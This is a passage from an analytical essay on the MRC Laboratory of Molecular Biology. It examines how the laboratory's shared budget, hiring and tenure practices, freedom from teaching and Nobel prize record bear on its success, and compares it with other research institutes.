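Perutz's theory depends on people helping one another once they have met, but neither the Paris study nor the Harvard studies observed that step. They recorded who was in a position to meet, who talked to whom, what people borrowed, and which joint proposals and papers resulted. If a scientist spent an afternoon fixing a neighbour's failed experiment and wanted no credit, the data would not show that help. Much of what the LMB's scientists say they value is help of this kind. Pelham lists advice, reagents, ideas and facilities, all freely given, and says that most people there take them for granted.

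The Harvard follow-up shows why a canteen might not produce such help on its own. Researchers in the same field who had met later cited each other's work between 2.8 and 6.7 times less than researchers from more distant fields who had not met. Lane and colleagues attribute this to competition, since the two were after the same grants and recognition, and a conversation could show each of them how close the other was. Citations are a crude measure of rivalry, but the explanation is plausible and would apply at many universities.

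The shared budget weakens this rivalry at the LMB, and people who use the same microscope need to stay on good terms. Henderson told Connor that he liked to think everyone shared in the success of any one individual. Shared instruments also start conversations, because two people waiting for the same machine have a problem in common.

A canteen can probably help researchers exchange ideas even if they don't pool their money. People share ideas easily because they still have them afterwards. Crick persuaded Sanger to take an interest in nucleic acids before the two shared a laboratory, a budget or a lunch table. The neighbouring researchers Catalini studied learned from each other and sometimes wrote papers together without pooling their money.

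Without a shared budget, help that takes the giver's time or materials depends on friendship or on the hope of a joint paper, and a young scientist with a grant to renew will ration it. Acting on a new idea also takes money that can be reallocated, which the LMB's division heads have and a scientist halfway through a project grant usually does not. I can only guess at the relative importance of the canteen and the shared budget, because none of these studies compared the same canteen with and without one. University departments with a popular tea room but separately funded groups would make a good comparison, particularly if someone recorded who helped whom as well as who published together.

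## Hiring, permanent posts and freedom from teaching

The LMB lets its group leaders choose their own research problems. It has to hire them carefully because it can influence their work only slightly afterwards. It has about 55 group leader posts. Most of its other scientists are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who have a doctorate and a temporary job. Nearly all of these students and postdocs eventually have to leave.

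### Two postdocs and two students

According to the laboratory's *What We Offer*, between 20 and 30 doctoral students arrive each year, and more than 100 are there at any time. A student applies to join a particular group, usually for a defined project, and spends three or four years on full-time research. The LMB does not award degrees, so its students register with the University of Cambridge and join one of its colleges. They can take the university's courses, but they learn mainly by working with their supervisor. When doctoral funding runs out, the laboratory often pays students for a little longer so they can finish and publish their work. More than 85 per cent go on to a science-related job or further training.

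Postdocs are the largest group of scientists, numbering about 200 according to the laboratory's *Postdocs* page. According to an older page, *Postdoc Opportunities*, they usually stay for one to three years, with little chance of an extension, and most took their doctorates elsewhere. In about 2024, almost three-quarters came from outside the United Kingdom, according to the *Recruitment* page.

Each group gets core funding for two postdocs and two students, Lori Passmore and Sjors Scheres said when they advertised a post in Structural Studies in early 2026. Across 55 groups that pays for 110 postdocs, so the laboratory's other 90 or so must have different support. Some groups may receive more than the standard allowance, and many postdocs win their own fellowships, which the laboratory encourages. Fellowships are competitive grants, so postdocs are less free from grant applications than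 their group leaders.

Very few postdocs can hope to stay. If group leaders stay for twenty years on average and postdocs for three, fewer than three group leader posts open each year, while about 67 postdocs leave. Even if the LMB hired nobody from outside, only about one postdoc in 24 would become a group leader there.

The MRC has sometimes offered a step before the tenure track. The Medical Research Council's *Research Group Leader*, an advertisement for a post in the Neurobiology Division, listed two levels of appointment. A candidate not ready for the tenure track could become a Senior Investigator Scientist and lead a project with the support of Greg Jefferis, an established group leader. This was partly meant to show whether the person could later run a group alone.

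### "Bright, flexible and imaginative"

Most new group leaders are young scientists starting their first group. Pelham wrote that the LMB looks for people who are "bright, flexible and imaginative", and that these qualities matter more than the exact area they have worked in. This makes sense for a post that may last thirty years, since a technique that a scientist was hired for may become obsolete in that time.

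The laboratory's advertisements are narrower than this principle. Each post belongs to a division, and some to a field within it. For the post of *Research Group Leader in Chemical/Synthetic Biology*, the laboratory's main criteria were scientific excellence and "potential for synergy with existing research programmes", and it wanted an excellent publication record.

The job description for the Structural Studies post, the Medical Research Council's *Research group leader tenure track*, requires that a candidate's proposed research "meshes well" with the division's present and future science. Candidates must also show that they can solve problems that look intractable. A significant track record, with an emphasis on "quality rather than quantity", is desirable but not essential. Passmore and Scheres asked applicants for a covering letter, a CV and a three-page research proposal, which is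 too short for a detailed five-year plan.

Fit with the division evidently matters more than Pelham implied. But the Structural Studies post was open to anyone who studied large biological molecules, by experiment or by computer, at any scale from the molecule to the cell, and to people who mainly develop new methods.

In October 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology advertised for two more group leaders, one in Structural Studies and one in Cell Biology, with applications due by 30 November. It invited candidates to bring their "boldest ideas" and offered appointments with tenure or on the tenure track, so an established scientist could move straight into a permanent post.

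### Six years to a decision

A new tenure-track group leader has six years before the laboratory decides whether to make the post permanent, according to the laboratory's *Group Leaders*. Parental leave and exceptional circumstances extend this period. A tenured leader's appointment has no end date, but a committee of outside experts reviews the leader's work every seven years, separately from the five-yearly review of the whole institute.

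Six years is short for the kind of problem the LMB likes its scientists to take on, so much depends on how it judges unfinished work. *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (King's College London, 2024), a summary of the study by Velu and two colleagues, reports that the LMB sets no strict publication targets for tenure, which gives scientists room to fail. The laboratory also counts it as a success when colleagues in the building use a group's tools.

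A group leader who spent five years on a new detector and published three papers would lose their case under a target of two papers a year. The case would look much stronger if the people deciding could walk down the corridor and find four groups waiting to use the detector.

However, judgement without targets gives the judges more power. *Key attributes of successful research institutes*, by the biologists Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann, discusses this risk in recruitment. An institute that picks its own people can move quickly and follow a clear strategy, but it can also become biased or nepotistic when nobody challenges its views. Outside assessors are more objective, though they may settle on a safe candidate or choose someone who does not understand the institute. The three biologists base their advice on experience, not data. Teichmann trained at the LMB and worked there for about twelve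 years.

Bradke and colleagues also consider whether an institute should offer tenure. Without it, new people keep arriving and the institute can change direction by hiring. But good candidates may go somewhere more secure unless the institute offers longer contracts and more generous funding.

Venki Ramakrishnan, who benefited from a permanent post at the LMB, thinks that tenure works only with a retirement age. In Times Higher Education's *Venki Ramakrishnan* (2024), he complained of researchers who "hang around forever" and doubted that people in their seventies are as bold as they were at 35. In a laboratory with a fixed number of groups, each extra year that a group leader stays delays a younger scientist's appointment by a year. If the average stay in the example above rose from twenty years to twenty-five, vacancies would fall by a fifth.

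The LMB's partial answer is to let retired scientists keep working as emeritus members. According to the laboratory, Perutz did so until shortly before his death in 2002. In those years he moved from studying haemoglobin to studying Huntington's disease, which is a rather good counterexample to Ramakrishnan's point about boldness.

The laboratory's published terms do not cover what happens after the tenure decision. Leaders who do not get tenure presumably have to look for posts elsewhere, where some of the LMB's advantages become handicaps. They lose the core funding, and universities will usually want evidence that they can win grants and teach, neither of which the LMB has required for six years. However, they have had six years of research with excellent equipment and probably have good papers. A record of what became of everyone who started a group at the LMB in the past thirty years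 would show how hard it is to get tenure and how much failing to get it harms a career.

### Home-grown scientists

King's College London also reports that the LMB deliberately promotes its own people, despite the usual worry about "knowledge inbreeding". Löwe and Winter, for example, worked there as junior scientists before they led their own groups.

Hiring people who already work in the laboratory has advantages. After three years of working beside someone, colleagues know how that person reacts when an experiment fails, which a panel cannot learn from a three-page proposal. Someone used to sharing reagents and instruments is also more likely to keep doing so.

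The usual objection to hiring people where they trained is that they bring in fewer new ideas and know fewer outsiders. The best-known study to find this, by Hugo Horta and colleagues in 2010, examined academics in Mexico. Those who worked at the university that had trained them published about 15 per cent fewer peer-reviewed papers than others, and were 40 per cent less likely to exchange important information with colleagues elsewhere. The disadvantage also appeared in leading research universities, so it did not simply reflect weak institutions hiring weak candidates.

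The finding applies poorly to the LMB, because Horta and colleagues studied people who took a doctorate at a university and then got a job there. Most LMB postdocs took their doctorates elsewhere, so a postdoc who becomes a group leader has usually brought ideas and contacts from at least one other laboratory. About 40 per cent of the group leaders come from outside the United Kingdom. A constant flow of visitors could protect the LMB from the insularity Horta and colleagues found, but a laboratory that promoted its own people without that flow might become insular.

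The praise for home-grown talent rests on weaker evidence than the warning against it. To test the praise, Velu and his colleagues would need to compare the later work of leaders the LMB promoted with that of leaders it hired from outside.

### What a Cambridge lecturer does

Lecturers in Cambridge University's science departments give lectures, set and mark examinations, supervise research students and share the administrative work. Many also teach small groups of undergraduates for a college. To run a research group, they normally have to win project grants as well.

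LMB group leaders supervise research students but do not have to do other teaching or raise grants. Postdocs do not have to teach either, although some choose to join a college and teach there. Bradke and colleagues describe light teaching and internal funding as the general philosophy of research institutes, so the LMB is not unusual in this.

Group leaders also have duties besides research. The Medical Research Council's job description lists 21 responsibilities, including hiring and managing staff, buying equipment, protecting patents, talking to the public, refereeing other people's funding applications and sitting on expert committees. Leaders must also obtain the resources their programme needs and submit the programme for peer review under MRC rules. The people they have to persuade to fund their work are mostly colleagues.

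It is hard to establish whether freedom from teaching makes scientists more productive. The most-cited evidence is a meta-analysis by Hattie and Marsh (1996). *The relationship between research and teaching* pools 58 studies containing 498 correlations between how well academics taught and how well they did research. The average correlation was 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Teaching and research performance therefore shared less than half of one per cent of their variation.

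Hattie and Marsh looked back on this work and its critics in *One journey to unravel the relationship between research and teaching* (2004). Many academics had been furious because they believed that good research and good teaching improve each other. Others had used the result to argue for funding the two separately. Hattie and Marsh rejected that argument too, because a correlation of zero means good researchers are about as likely as anyone else to teach well.

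The figures on time are more relevant to the LMB. Academics who spent more time on teaching spent somewhat less on research (a correlation of −0.17), and those who spent more time on research published more. But each extra hour of teaching took less than an hour from research, because much of the time for research came from activities other than teaching. Relieving a lecturer of ten hours of teaching a week would therefore probably add fewer than ten hours of research.

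In a later survey of 182 academics at one university, Hattie and Marsh estimated the effects of ability, motivation and time together. Academics who rated their own research ability highly published much more, and the time they spent on research made no significant further difference. This may not mean that the LMB gains more from choosing able people than from freeing their time, because people presumably judge their ability partly by what they have published, so high output may lead to high ratings.

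These were also ordinary university academics. Comparing a lecturer who teaches eight hours a week with one who teaches four reveals little about a scientist who has no lectures, exams to mark or grant deadlines for twenty years. The LMB removes all three burdens at once, and the freedom from grant applications may well matter most.

Freedom from teaching also has a drawback that counts of papers do not measure. Undergraduates rarely meet the LMB's scientists, and the laboratory recruits students and postdocs whom universities have already taught for years.

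### Venki Ramakrishnan leaves Utah

Ramakrishnan gave up a lot for these terms when he moved to Cambridge in 1999. He had started work on the ribosome in 1978, when he joined a team at Yale that was using neutrons to locate its proteins. Neutrons could not show where the atoms were, so he took a course in crystallography in 1988. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Venki Ramakrishnan > CV*, he took a year's sabbatical at the LMB in 1991 to learn more crystallography under Aaron Klug. The LMB therefore knew him well before it hired him.

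In 1995 Venki Ramakrishnan became a professor at the University of Utah, where he studied the smaller of the ribosome's two parts, the one that reads the genetic code. He wanted to know the position of every atom in it. Others had worked on the ribosome's structure for fifteen years, and he had no idea how long he would need, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Venki Ramakrishnan joins fractal faculty*.

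On the day Ramakrishnan won the Nobel prize, Dana Carroll, who had chaired his department, explained to the University of Utah (2009) why Ramakrishnan had left Utah for the LMB. Ramakrishnan doubted that American agencies would keep funding his risky and technically difficult work, and the LMB offered free technical help and materials. Carroll raised his salary to keep him, which made the pay cut he would take by moving larger. When Carroll asked what else he could do, Ramakrishnan said there was probably nothing. Ramakrishnan later put the cut at about 40 per cent, or closer to 50 allowing for the cost of living. He told Times Higher Education that he had thought of the LMB as "a workers' paradise", and told the Santa Fe Institute that the decision was perhaps "a bit romantic".

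He limited the risk of the move by taking leave of absence from Utah and staying on its faculty until October 2000, eighteen months after he started his group at the LMB.

He did not need that long. His group began on 16 April 1999, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, and he announced a major breakthrough at a conference in Denmark that June, while the rest of his team was still in Utah. Two papers in *Nature* followed in 2000. His co-authors included William Clemons, a doctoral student at Utah, and Brian Wimberly, a postdoc who had moved to England with him.

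No laboratory's culture could produce a result like that in two months, and Ramakrishnan and his team had done much of the preparation in Utah, as Carroll was keen to point out. At that stage the LMB gave him something like insurance, because he would still have had a laboratory if the structure had taken ten years. Knowing this made him willing to stake his career on the structure. He hardly needed the protection in the end, although the LMB's technical help may have speeded up the final stages.

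Steitz and Yonath, who shared the prize, published their own ribosome structures at about the same time, so solving the problem didn't require a post at the LMB, although Steitz had similar terms as a Howard Hughes investigator. The LMB's terms explain why one of the three prize-winners was working in Cambridge much better than they explain why the ribosome's structure was solved. They attracted a scientist who was already close to an answer, and any comparison of laboratories would have to treat that as a selection effect.

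### Pay, visas and who is missing

A scientist starting a group in Structural Studies in 2026 could expect £67,979 to £76,868 a year, according to the laboratory's *Research Group Leader Tenure Track*. The post also came with 40.5 days' holiday, access to a nursery on the campus and a defined benefit pension, which depends on salary and length of service rather than investment returns. Biotechnology companies recruit from the same pool and can add bonuses and shares, so the LMB is unlikely to match their pay. Some LMB group leaders get round this by founding companies. Leo James, for example, co-founded Trimtech Therapeutics.

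Modest pay may help the LMB select committed scientists, because it puts off people who do not care much about the research. But it also puts off committed people who cannot afford it, such as a scientist with young children whose partner would have to give up a job to move. Ramakrishnan, who had been a professor on a good American salary, could afford the sacrifice.

Foreign scientists must also pay for a visa and a health surcharge. Ramakrishnan told Times Higher Education that he might not have come under Britain's current visa rules, and the surcharge had risen by 66 per cent to £1,035 a year. The LMB lets new group leaders reclaim both costs, but only after they have started work.

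The laboratory seems to have a smaller share of women among its group leaders than in more junior posts, judging by two of its job advertisements. For the 2026 group leader post, it particularly welcomed applications from women, minority ethnic and disabled candidates because all three groups were under-represented. In August, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (2026) advertised a fixed-term post paying £44,801 to £47,071 and extended this welcome only to minority ethnic and disabled candidates. This is thin evidence, but it agrees with the report for the 2021 review, which found too few women at certain career stages.

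The six-year trial probably contributes to the imbalance between men and women, because it often falls in the years when scientists have children. An extension for parental leave makes up for the months away from work but not for the slower months that follow. Promotion from within can make the imbalance worse, since it relies on senior people noticing promising junior colleagues, and in the LMB's early decades nearly all the senior people were men.

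The laboratory has tried to widen its postdoctoral intake. Its Career Returner Fellowship employs people with doctorates for three years after they have spent at least twelve months away from research. It has also reserved two of its three-year Rising Talent Fellowships for scientists of Black heritage, partly to provide role models. Fellows who finish either scheme still have to compete with other postdocs for two or three group leader posts a year, the stage at which the numbers narrow most.

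## Counting the Nobel prizes

People who hold the LMB up as a model usually cite its Nobel prizes, but they disagree about how many there are. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from different views of when a laboratory can claim a prize.

### Twelve prizes, sixteen people

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Nobel Prizes* lists 12 prizes, nine in chemistry and three in physiology or medicine, shared among 16 people. Sanger won twice, so the 16 people hold 17 awards. Pelham's 2013 count of nine prizes and 13 scientists predates the prizes won by Michael Levitt that October, Henderson in 2017 and Winter in 2018. A press article quoted in the laboratory's *Biology's Nobel molecule factory* gives fourteen laureates, split evenly between chemistry and medicine, which was correct before Levitt's prize if Sanger is counted twice.

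The management study *The strategy behind one of the most successful labs in the world* (Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig, 2024) mentions "a dozen Nobel prizewinners", and IfM also gives the number of scientists as 12. Both figures probably come from counting twelve prizes as twelve people.

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology also lists 12 laureates among its former staff, students and visitors. Physics Today put the extra prizes at eight in 2013, probably because its count predated John Gurdon's prize of October 2012. The two lists together cover 21 prizes rather than 24, because three of the former visitors and postdocs shared prizes that the LMB counts as its own. Thomas Steitz won with Ramakrishnan in 2009, and Martin Karplus and Arieh Warshel won with Levitt in 2013.

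The best rule for judging a laboratory is to count a prize if the winner did a substantial part of the prize-winning work there. This excludes Gurdon, who spent eleven years on the LMB's staff but won for experiments on frogs that he had done earlier at Oxford. It includes Levitt, who had left for Stanford long before his prize. The Nobel organisation's list, *Nobel laureates and research affiliations*, records where laureates worked when the prize was announced. By that rule the LMB would lose its 2002 and 2013 prizes, because all four winners had left.

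### Where and when they did the work

The dates below are approximate. Each span runs from the start of the work that the citation describes to its main publications.

| Award | LMB laureates | Subject | Years of work | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, chemistry | Sanger | Structure of insulin | 1943–55 | University biochemistry department |
| 1962, chemistry | Perutz, Kendrew | Structures of haemoglobin and myoglobin | 1937–59 | Cavendish Laboratory |
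| 1962, medicine | Crick, Watson | Structure of DNA | 1951–53 | Cavendish Laboratory |
| 1980, chemistry | Sanger | DNA sequencing | 1970–77 | LMB |
| 1982, chemistry | Klug | Crystallographic electron microscopy | 1964–80 | LMB |
| 1984, medicine | Köhler, Milstein | Monoclonal antibodies | 1974–75 | LMB |
| 1997, chemistry | Walker | How cells make ATP, their energy carrier | 1978–94 | LMB |
| 2002, medicine | Brenner, Sulston, Horvitz | Organ development and cell death in the worm | 1963–86 | LMB, then partly MIT |
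| 2009, chemistry | Ramakrishnan | Structure of the ribosome | 1995–2000 | Utah, then LMB |
| 2013, chemistry | Levitt | Computer models of chemical reactions | 1968–76 | LMB and the Weizmann Institute, Israel |
| 2017, chemistry | Henderson | Electron cryo-microscopy | 1973–90 | LMB |
| 2018, chemistry | Winter | Display of antibodies on viruses | 1989–94 | LMB and the MRC centre next door |

Sanger's insulin prize does not count under the rule, even for the old MRC unit, which leaves eleven prizes for the unit and the laboratory together. The work behind the two 1962 prizes predates the building, so the LMB's arrangements can have contributed to at most nine.

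Three of the nine prizes also recognise a good deal of work done elsewhere. Robert Horvitz had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by the time he found the genes that make a worm's cells kill themselves. Levitt did some of his modelling in Israel, and Ramakrishnan did much of his work in Utah. The work for the other six prizes was done at the LMB, apart from some use of other laboratories' microscopes and X-ray sources. The main results behind those six date from 1968, 1975, 1977, 1990 (twice) and 1994.

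The count is lower when based on shares of the prize money. LMB scientists shared most of these awards with scientists elsewhere, and Sanger, Walker and Winter each received only a quarter of a prize for their LMB work. The LMB's shares add up to about seven whole prizes, of which about four and a half are for work done after 1962.

Seven of the nine projects began before 1980, when the laboratory was much smaller than it is now. The awards often came long after the work. Sanger waited three years after his main sequencing paper, but Winter waited 28 years and Levitt 37. The prizes of 2013, 2017 and 2018 therefore reflect the LMB of the 1970s and 1980s more than the one in the new building.

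The LMB has not won since 2018. The 2026 medicine prize went to three scientists who learned to switch nerve cells on and off with light (The Straits Times, *American Deisseroth and Germans Hegemann and Nagel win 2026 Nobel medicine prize*, 2026). Two days later, the chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for work on mirror-image molecules (KSL, *Kagan and Soai win 2026 Nobel chemistry prize*, 2026). The eight-year gap is no sign of decline, because the LMB also won nothing between 1962 and 1980, when its scientists began the work for seven later prizes.

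### A dozen prizes by luck

Some institute must have the most prizes, and it will attract admiring studies. A useful comparison is the number of prizes the top institute would have if all the institutes were equally good and the prizes fell among them at random.

From 1958 to 2018 the Nobel committees gave 122 prizes in chemistry and medicine. Winners of one prize often work in different places, so suppose that two institutes earn credit for each, which makes about 240 credits. If 100 equally good institutes compete for them, each gets 2.4 on average. The chance that a particular institute gets exactly k credits is then close to the Poisson formula, which describes counts of rare, independent events:

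P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the average, 2.4. Adding the chances of 12 or more credits, with a small correction because the total number of credits is fixed, gives about seven in a million. That is the chance for an institute chosen in advance, which the LMB was not. The chance that at least one of the hundred institutes reaches 12 is about a hundred times greater, or 0.07 per cent.

A second calculation drops the assumption that each prize is independent of the last. A prize brings applicants, money and attention, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *LMB Nobel Prizes* dates the laboratory's international reputation to the double award of 1962. In this calculation, every institute starts with one lottery ticket and gains more each time it wins. If each prize adds a quarter of a ticket, an institute needs four prizes to be twice as likely to win the next one as an institute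 with none. If each prize adds a whole ticket, it needs only one.

The table gives the chance that at least one institute collects 12 or more credits out of 240:

| Equally good institutes | Average credits each | A prize adds nothing | A prize adds a quarter of a ticket | A prize adds a whole ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 17% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.07% | 8% | 80% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 12% |

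The result depends heavily on how many institutes were serious contenders, which nobody knows. Berkeley and the Pasteur Institute in Paris clearly were. A small university chemistry department had a smaller chance. Many chemistry prizes went to work that no molecular biologist could have done. Excluding those prizes would reduce both the credits and the competitors, so it is hard to say which way the result would move.

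The answer also depends on the counting rule. Nine is a fairer number than twelve for testing what the LMB did as an institute. If 100 institutes compete for the roughly 224 credits of 1963 to 2018, the chance that at least one reaches nine by luck is about 5 per cent, some seventy times the chance for twelve. If each institute starts with one lottery ticket and gains a quarter of a ticket with each prize, the chance of reaching nine rises to about 50 per cent.

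Luck alone among a hundred equally good institutes is an unlikely explanation of the LMB's record, though not an absurd one if the early prizes are excluded. Luck combined with a modest tendency for success to attract success explains the record easily. The quarter ticket and the whole ticket are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real effect.

The prize record cannot show, even in principle, whether the LMB was always better than other institutes or whether its early prizes helped it win later ones. A lottery in which each win earns extra tickets is a model called Pólya's urn. Mathematicians have proved that it produces exactly the same pattern of results as a lottery in which the institutes differ in quality from the start and prizes change nothing. Even the order in which prizes arrive does not help to tell the two apart. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such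 as why particular people came to the LMB.

Earlier Nobel prizes seem to have played a limited role in attracting the LMB scientists who won later ones. Sanger, Klug and Brenner had all joined before the prizes of October 1962 were announced, so those prizes cannot have drawn them. Ramakrishnan came much later, mainly for the secure funding and technical help, but he had first visited Klug's laboratory nine years after Klug won, and the LMB's reputation must have been part of its appeal.

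### Prizes per scientist and per pound

Schlagberger, Bornmann and Bauer (2016), in *At what institutions did Nobel laureates do their prize-winning work?*, traced all 155 science laureates from 1994 to 2014 to the institutions named on their decisive papers. Cambridge University led with eight, ahead of Berkeley and Bell Labs (the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T) with six each, and Rockefeller University and Harvard with four each. The LMB has no separate entry, and its scientists presumably make up most of Cambridge's eight. The LMB lists six laureates for those years.

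The LMB's count of six is the same as that of Berkeley, which has well over a thousand academics, and Bell Labs, which employed many thousands of people. In the mid-1990s the LMB had about 150 scientists, not counting students and visitors. Its count per head is far higher than either of theirs, although much of Berkeley's research is in subjects that have no Nobel prize, and most of Bell Labs' work was engineering.

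Rockefeller, in New York, is a closer match, since it also concentrates on biomedical research and is not much larger. The LMB's six laureates to Rockefeller's four are weak evidence of a real difference. If each of the ten were equally likely to come from either institute, a split at least that uneven would turn up about three times in four. Three of the LMB's six also shared one prize for work on the same worm. Schlagberger and colleagues warn that such small numbers are unreliable, and that nobody has a method for adjusting prize counts between institutions that work in different fields.

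The comparison by money is more lopsided. According to Technology Networks' *MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology Alumni Awarded Nobel Prize for Chemistry*, when Levitt won in 2013 the LMB had ten of the 21 Nobel prizes that MRC-funded scientists had won in the council's hundred years. Its core funding was then about £34 million a year, roughly 4 per cent of the MRC's spending of about £800 million. This comparison flatters the LMB, because most of the MRC's money goes to clinical trials, public health studies and other research that seldom wins Nobel prizes. It also compares a century of prizes with one year's budget. Even so, these objections do not fully explain the difference between the LMB's 4 per cent share of the money and its nearly half share of the prizes.

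Citations give a more recent picture. Gebel and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the LMB's output from 2015 to 2019 was among the world's 10 per cent most-cited papers. An average institution would have 10 per cent by definition, and leading universities usually have 15 to 25 per cent. However, weaker departments lower the universities' averages, and the LMB's tools probably raise its figure. Scientists who solve a structure with an LMB program such as RELION normally cite the paper that introduced it, so one good program can gather thousands of citations.

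The figure has two advantages over the prize list. It rests on many papers instead of a dozen awards, and it covers years long after the LMB lost its head start in molecular biology.

### A young field and its founders

That head start is the main alternative to good organisation as an explanation for the prizes. In the 1950s and 1960s most of the central questions of molecular biology were open, and few people had the tools to answer them. Anyone competent who arrived early had a good chance of a great discovery. On this view, the LMB's founders succeeded because they were early, and the way they organised the lab, including its canteen, had little to do with it.

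The dates in the table fit this account fairly well. The laboratory has grown several-fold since 1962, yet only two of the nine projects began after 1980. If organisation alone explained the prizes, and it stayed much the same, more scientists should have won more prizes. But the long wait for awards would produce a similar pattern, because the committees may not yet have recognised work from the 1990s and 2000s.

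The Pasteur Institute also entered molecular biology early. François Jacob, André Lwoff and Jacques Monod won the 1965 Nobel prize for work there showing how cells control their genes. The institute has had one more Nobel prize since then, in 2008 for the discovery of HIV, so being early was evidently not enough to produce a long run of prizes. This is a rough comparison, because it rests on one institute and Pasteur has always worked on infectious diseases as well.

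The founders' own talent is harder to rule out as an explanation for the prizes. Sanger's career is the closest thing in the record to an experiment. He won one prize for work in an ordinary university department and another for work at the LMB, so he did not need the LMB to do work of that standard.

Sanger's influence extended well beyond his own prizes. He encouraged Milstein to take up immunology, brought John Walker to the laboratory and gave Winter a post when his fellowship ran out. Sulston and Horvitz worked on the worm that Brenner had chosen to study. Six of the nine prizes can be traced in this way to Sanger, Klug or Brenner, all of whom had joined Perutz by 1962. Copying the laboratory's committee, workshops and canteen might not produce similar results without three such scientists.

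Talent and organisation are difficult to separate at the LMB because recruiting was one of the laboratory's main jobs. Walker and Winter were not famous when they were hired, and choosing them was a success for the way the laboratory worked as well as for Sanger's judgement. After Sanger, one of the founders, retired in 1983, the laboratory also supported work on which Henderson's, Winter's and Ramakrishnan's prizes all depended.

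### Work that won nothing

Schlagberger and colleagues note that many scientists who deserved a Nobel prize never received one, for reasons that had little to do with their research. The LMB has its own examples. Crick and Brenner showed that the genetic code is read three letters at a time, but the 1968 prize for the code went to three scientists in the United States. Neither the wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system nor the confocal microscope won a Nobel prize.

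The count also depends on what the committees prefer to reward. In the same 21 years, 43 per cent of chemistry prizes were for methods, against 14 per cent of medicine prizes. Five of the LMB's six prizes for methods were in chemistry. If the chemistry committee had been as reluctant as the medicine committee to reward methods, the LMB could have done the same research and won noticeably fewer prizes.

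At most three people can share a Nobel prize. This limit suits a laboratory of small groups, but it leaves out most of the people who helped. John McCafferty, whose experiments put antibodies on the surface of viruses, and Eileen Southgate, who spent years tracing nerve fibres by hand, are not among the laureates.

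## Comparable institutes and deliberate copies

The LMB's history alone cannot show which of its habits mattered, because nearly all of them were in place while its scientists made their discoveries. Comparison with other institutes can help, since a habit is not necessary for success if a successful institute lacked it, and not sufficient if an ordinary one had it.

### "None of these discoveries was serendipitous"

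The most thorough attempt to explain the laboratory from the inside is the study that Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig published in *Nature* in June 2024. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024), it began as a project on the LMB's strategy that Vidal-Puig, a professor of metabolism at Cambridge, wrote for Velu's class during an executive MBA. The two discussed it for years and eventually wrote it up with Gebel, then a doctoral student in management, using the LMB's archive and interviews.

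They credit features such as the LMB's small sharing groups, its promotion from within and the way it judges groups for tenure. King's College London also lists a "fail fast" approach, in which the laboratory reviews projects every five years and can end them, freeing people and money for other work.

This can still be compatible with the thirty-one years Perutz needed to place the atoms in haemoglobin, because core funding allows a review to end a project without ending the scientist's job. But King's does not report how many projects reviews have stopped.

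Gebel and his colleagues write in the study that "None of these discoveries was serendipitous". Winter's injury and the unit's unplanned turn to DNA suggest that this is too strong. Their milder claim, that the LMB's organisation makes discoveries more likely, may well be true.

A study of the LMB alone cannot test even the milder claim, because everything in the building accompanied the discoveries, whether or not it contributed to them. In the early years that included Audrey Martin's dog, Slippers, whom Bynum mentions in a passage quoted in Physics Today. Common sense, not archival evidence, rules out the dog as a cause of the Nobel prizes, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the canteen or the executive committee contributed.

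### Liebig's bulbs, Pavlov's dogs and Morgan's flies

Bynum's October 2012 essay in *Nature* compares the LMB with three older laboratories. One was Justus von Liebig's at Giessen, in Germany, where he taught chemistry from 1824 to 1852. He devised a glass apparatus with five bulbs that made it much easier to measure the carbon in a compound, so his students could do analyses that had been slow even for experts.

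Ivan Pavlov ran his physiology laboratory in St Petersburg rather like a factory. Between 1891 and 1904 about a hundred assistants passed through it, most of them doctors who wanted a research degree. Pavlov gave them topics, along with surgically prepared dogs whose digestive juices they could collect and measure over long periods.

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University bred fruit flies in one crowded room and worked out that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes. The group was informal enough for an undergraduate, Alfred Sturtevant, to draw the first genetic map.

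According to Physics Today, the LMB stood out for its egalitarianism. Morgan's fly room was also quite egalitarian. Pavlov's laboratory plainly was not, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1904, so a laboratory can succeed without treating its scientists as equals. Each of the four laboratories had a method that let many young people repeat an experiment that had been slow or impossible before. At the LMB, X-ray analysis, DNA sequencing and Brenner's worm all made this possible.

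That idea is useful, but four famous laboratories are not much better evidence than one. Historians rarely write about chemists who built good apparatus and whose students did nothing notable with it.

Physics Today adds Bell Labs to the comparable institutes. Its scientists and engineers shared the title "member of the technical staff". Seven of them used it on a 1977 paper, although one was the president of Bell Labs and others ran departments. Bell Labs still had an ordinary hierarchy, so the shared title was more a matter of manners than of who had power.

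### Two hundred research organisations

J. Rogers Hollingsworth, an American historian and sociologist, spent more than a decade on a much wider comparison. His *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002) reports case studies that he and his colleagues made in about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

He defined a major discovery as one that gave scientists in several fields a new way of thinking about an important problem. He identified these discoveries from the Nobel prizes and four other awards. The Nobel archives for the years up to 1940 were open to him, so for that period he added discoveries that had come close to a prize. He credited every organisation where scientists did work directly tied to the discovery, which is close to the rule used to credit the LMB with nine prizes.

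Only six organisations made large numbers of major discoveries in biomedical science: Rockefeller University (which led the list), the Pasteur Institute, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, the Johns Hopkins medical school and Cambridge University. The LMB's discoveries presumably count towards Cambridge's total.

Hollingsworth also studied organisations that had excellent reputations and distinguished scientists but had rarely made a major discovery. This control group makes his work stronger than any study of the LMB alone. The successful organisations could hire and start new lines of work without outside permission, and could change direction quickly. They brought together scientists from a moderate range of fields who talked often, at meals as well as seminars. Their leaders could see where a field was going and could criticise people without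 discouraging them.

The less successful organisations tended to have sharply separated departments, each of which hired its own people and raised its own money. They had more central bureaucracy, and some covered so many fields that their scientists could not follow one another's work. These faults were most common in very large organisations.

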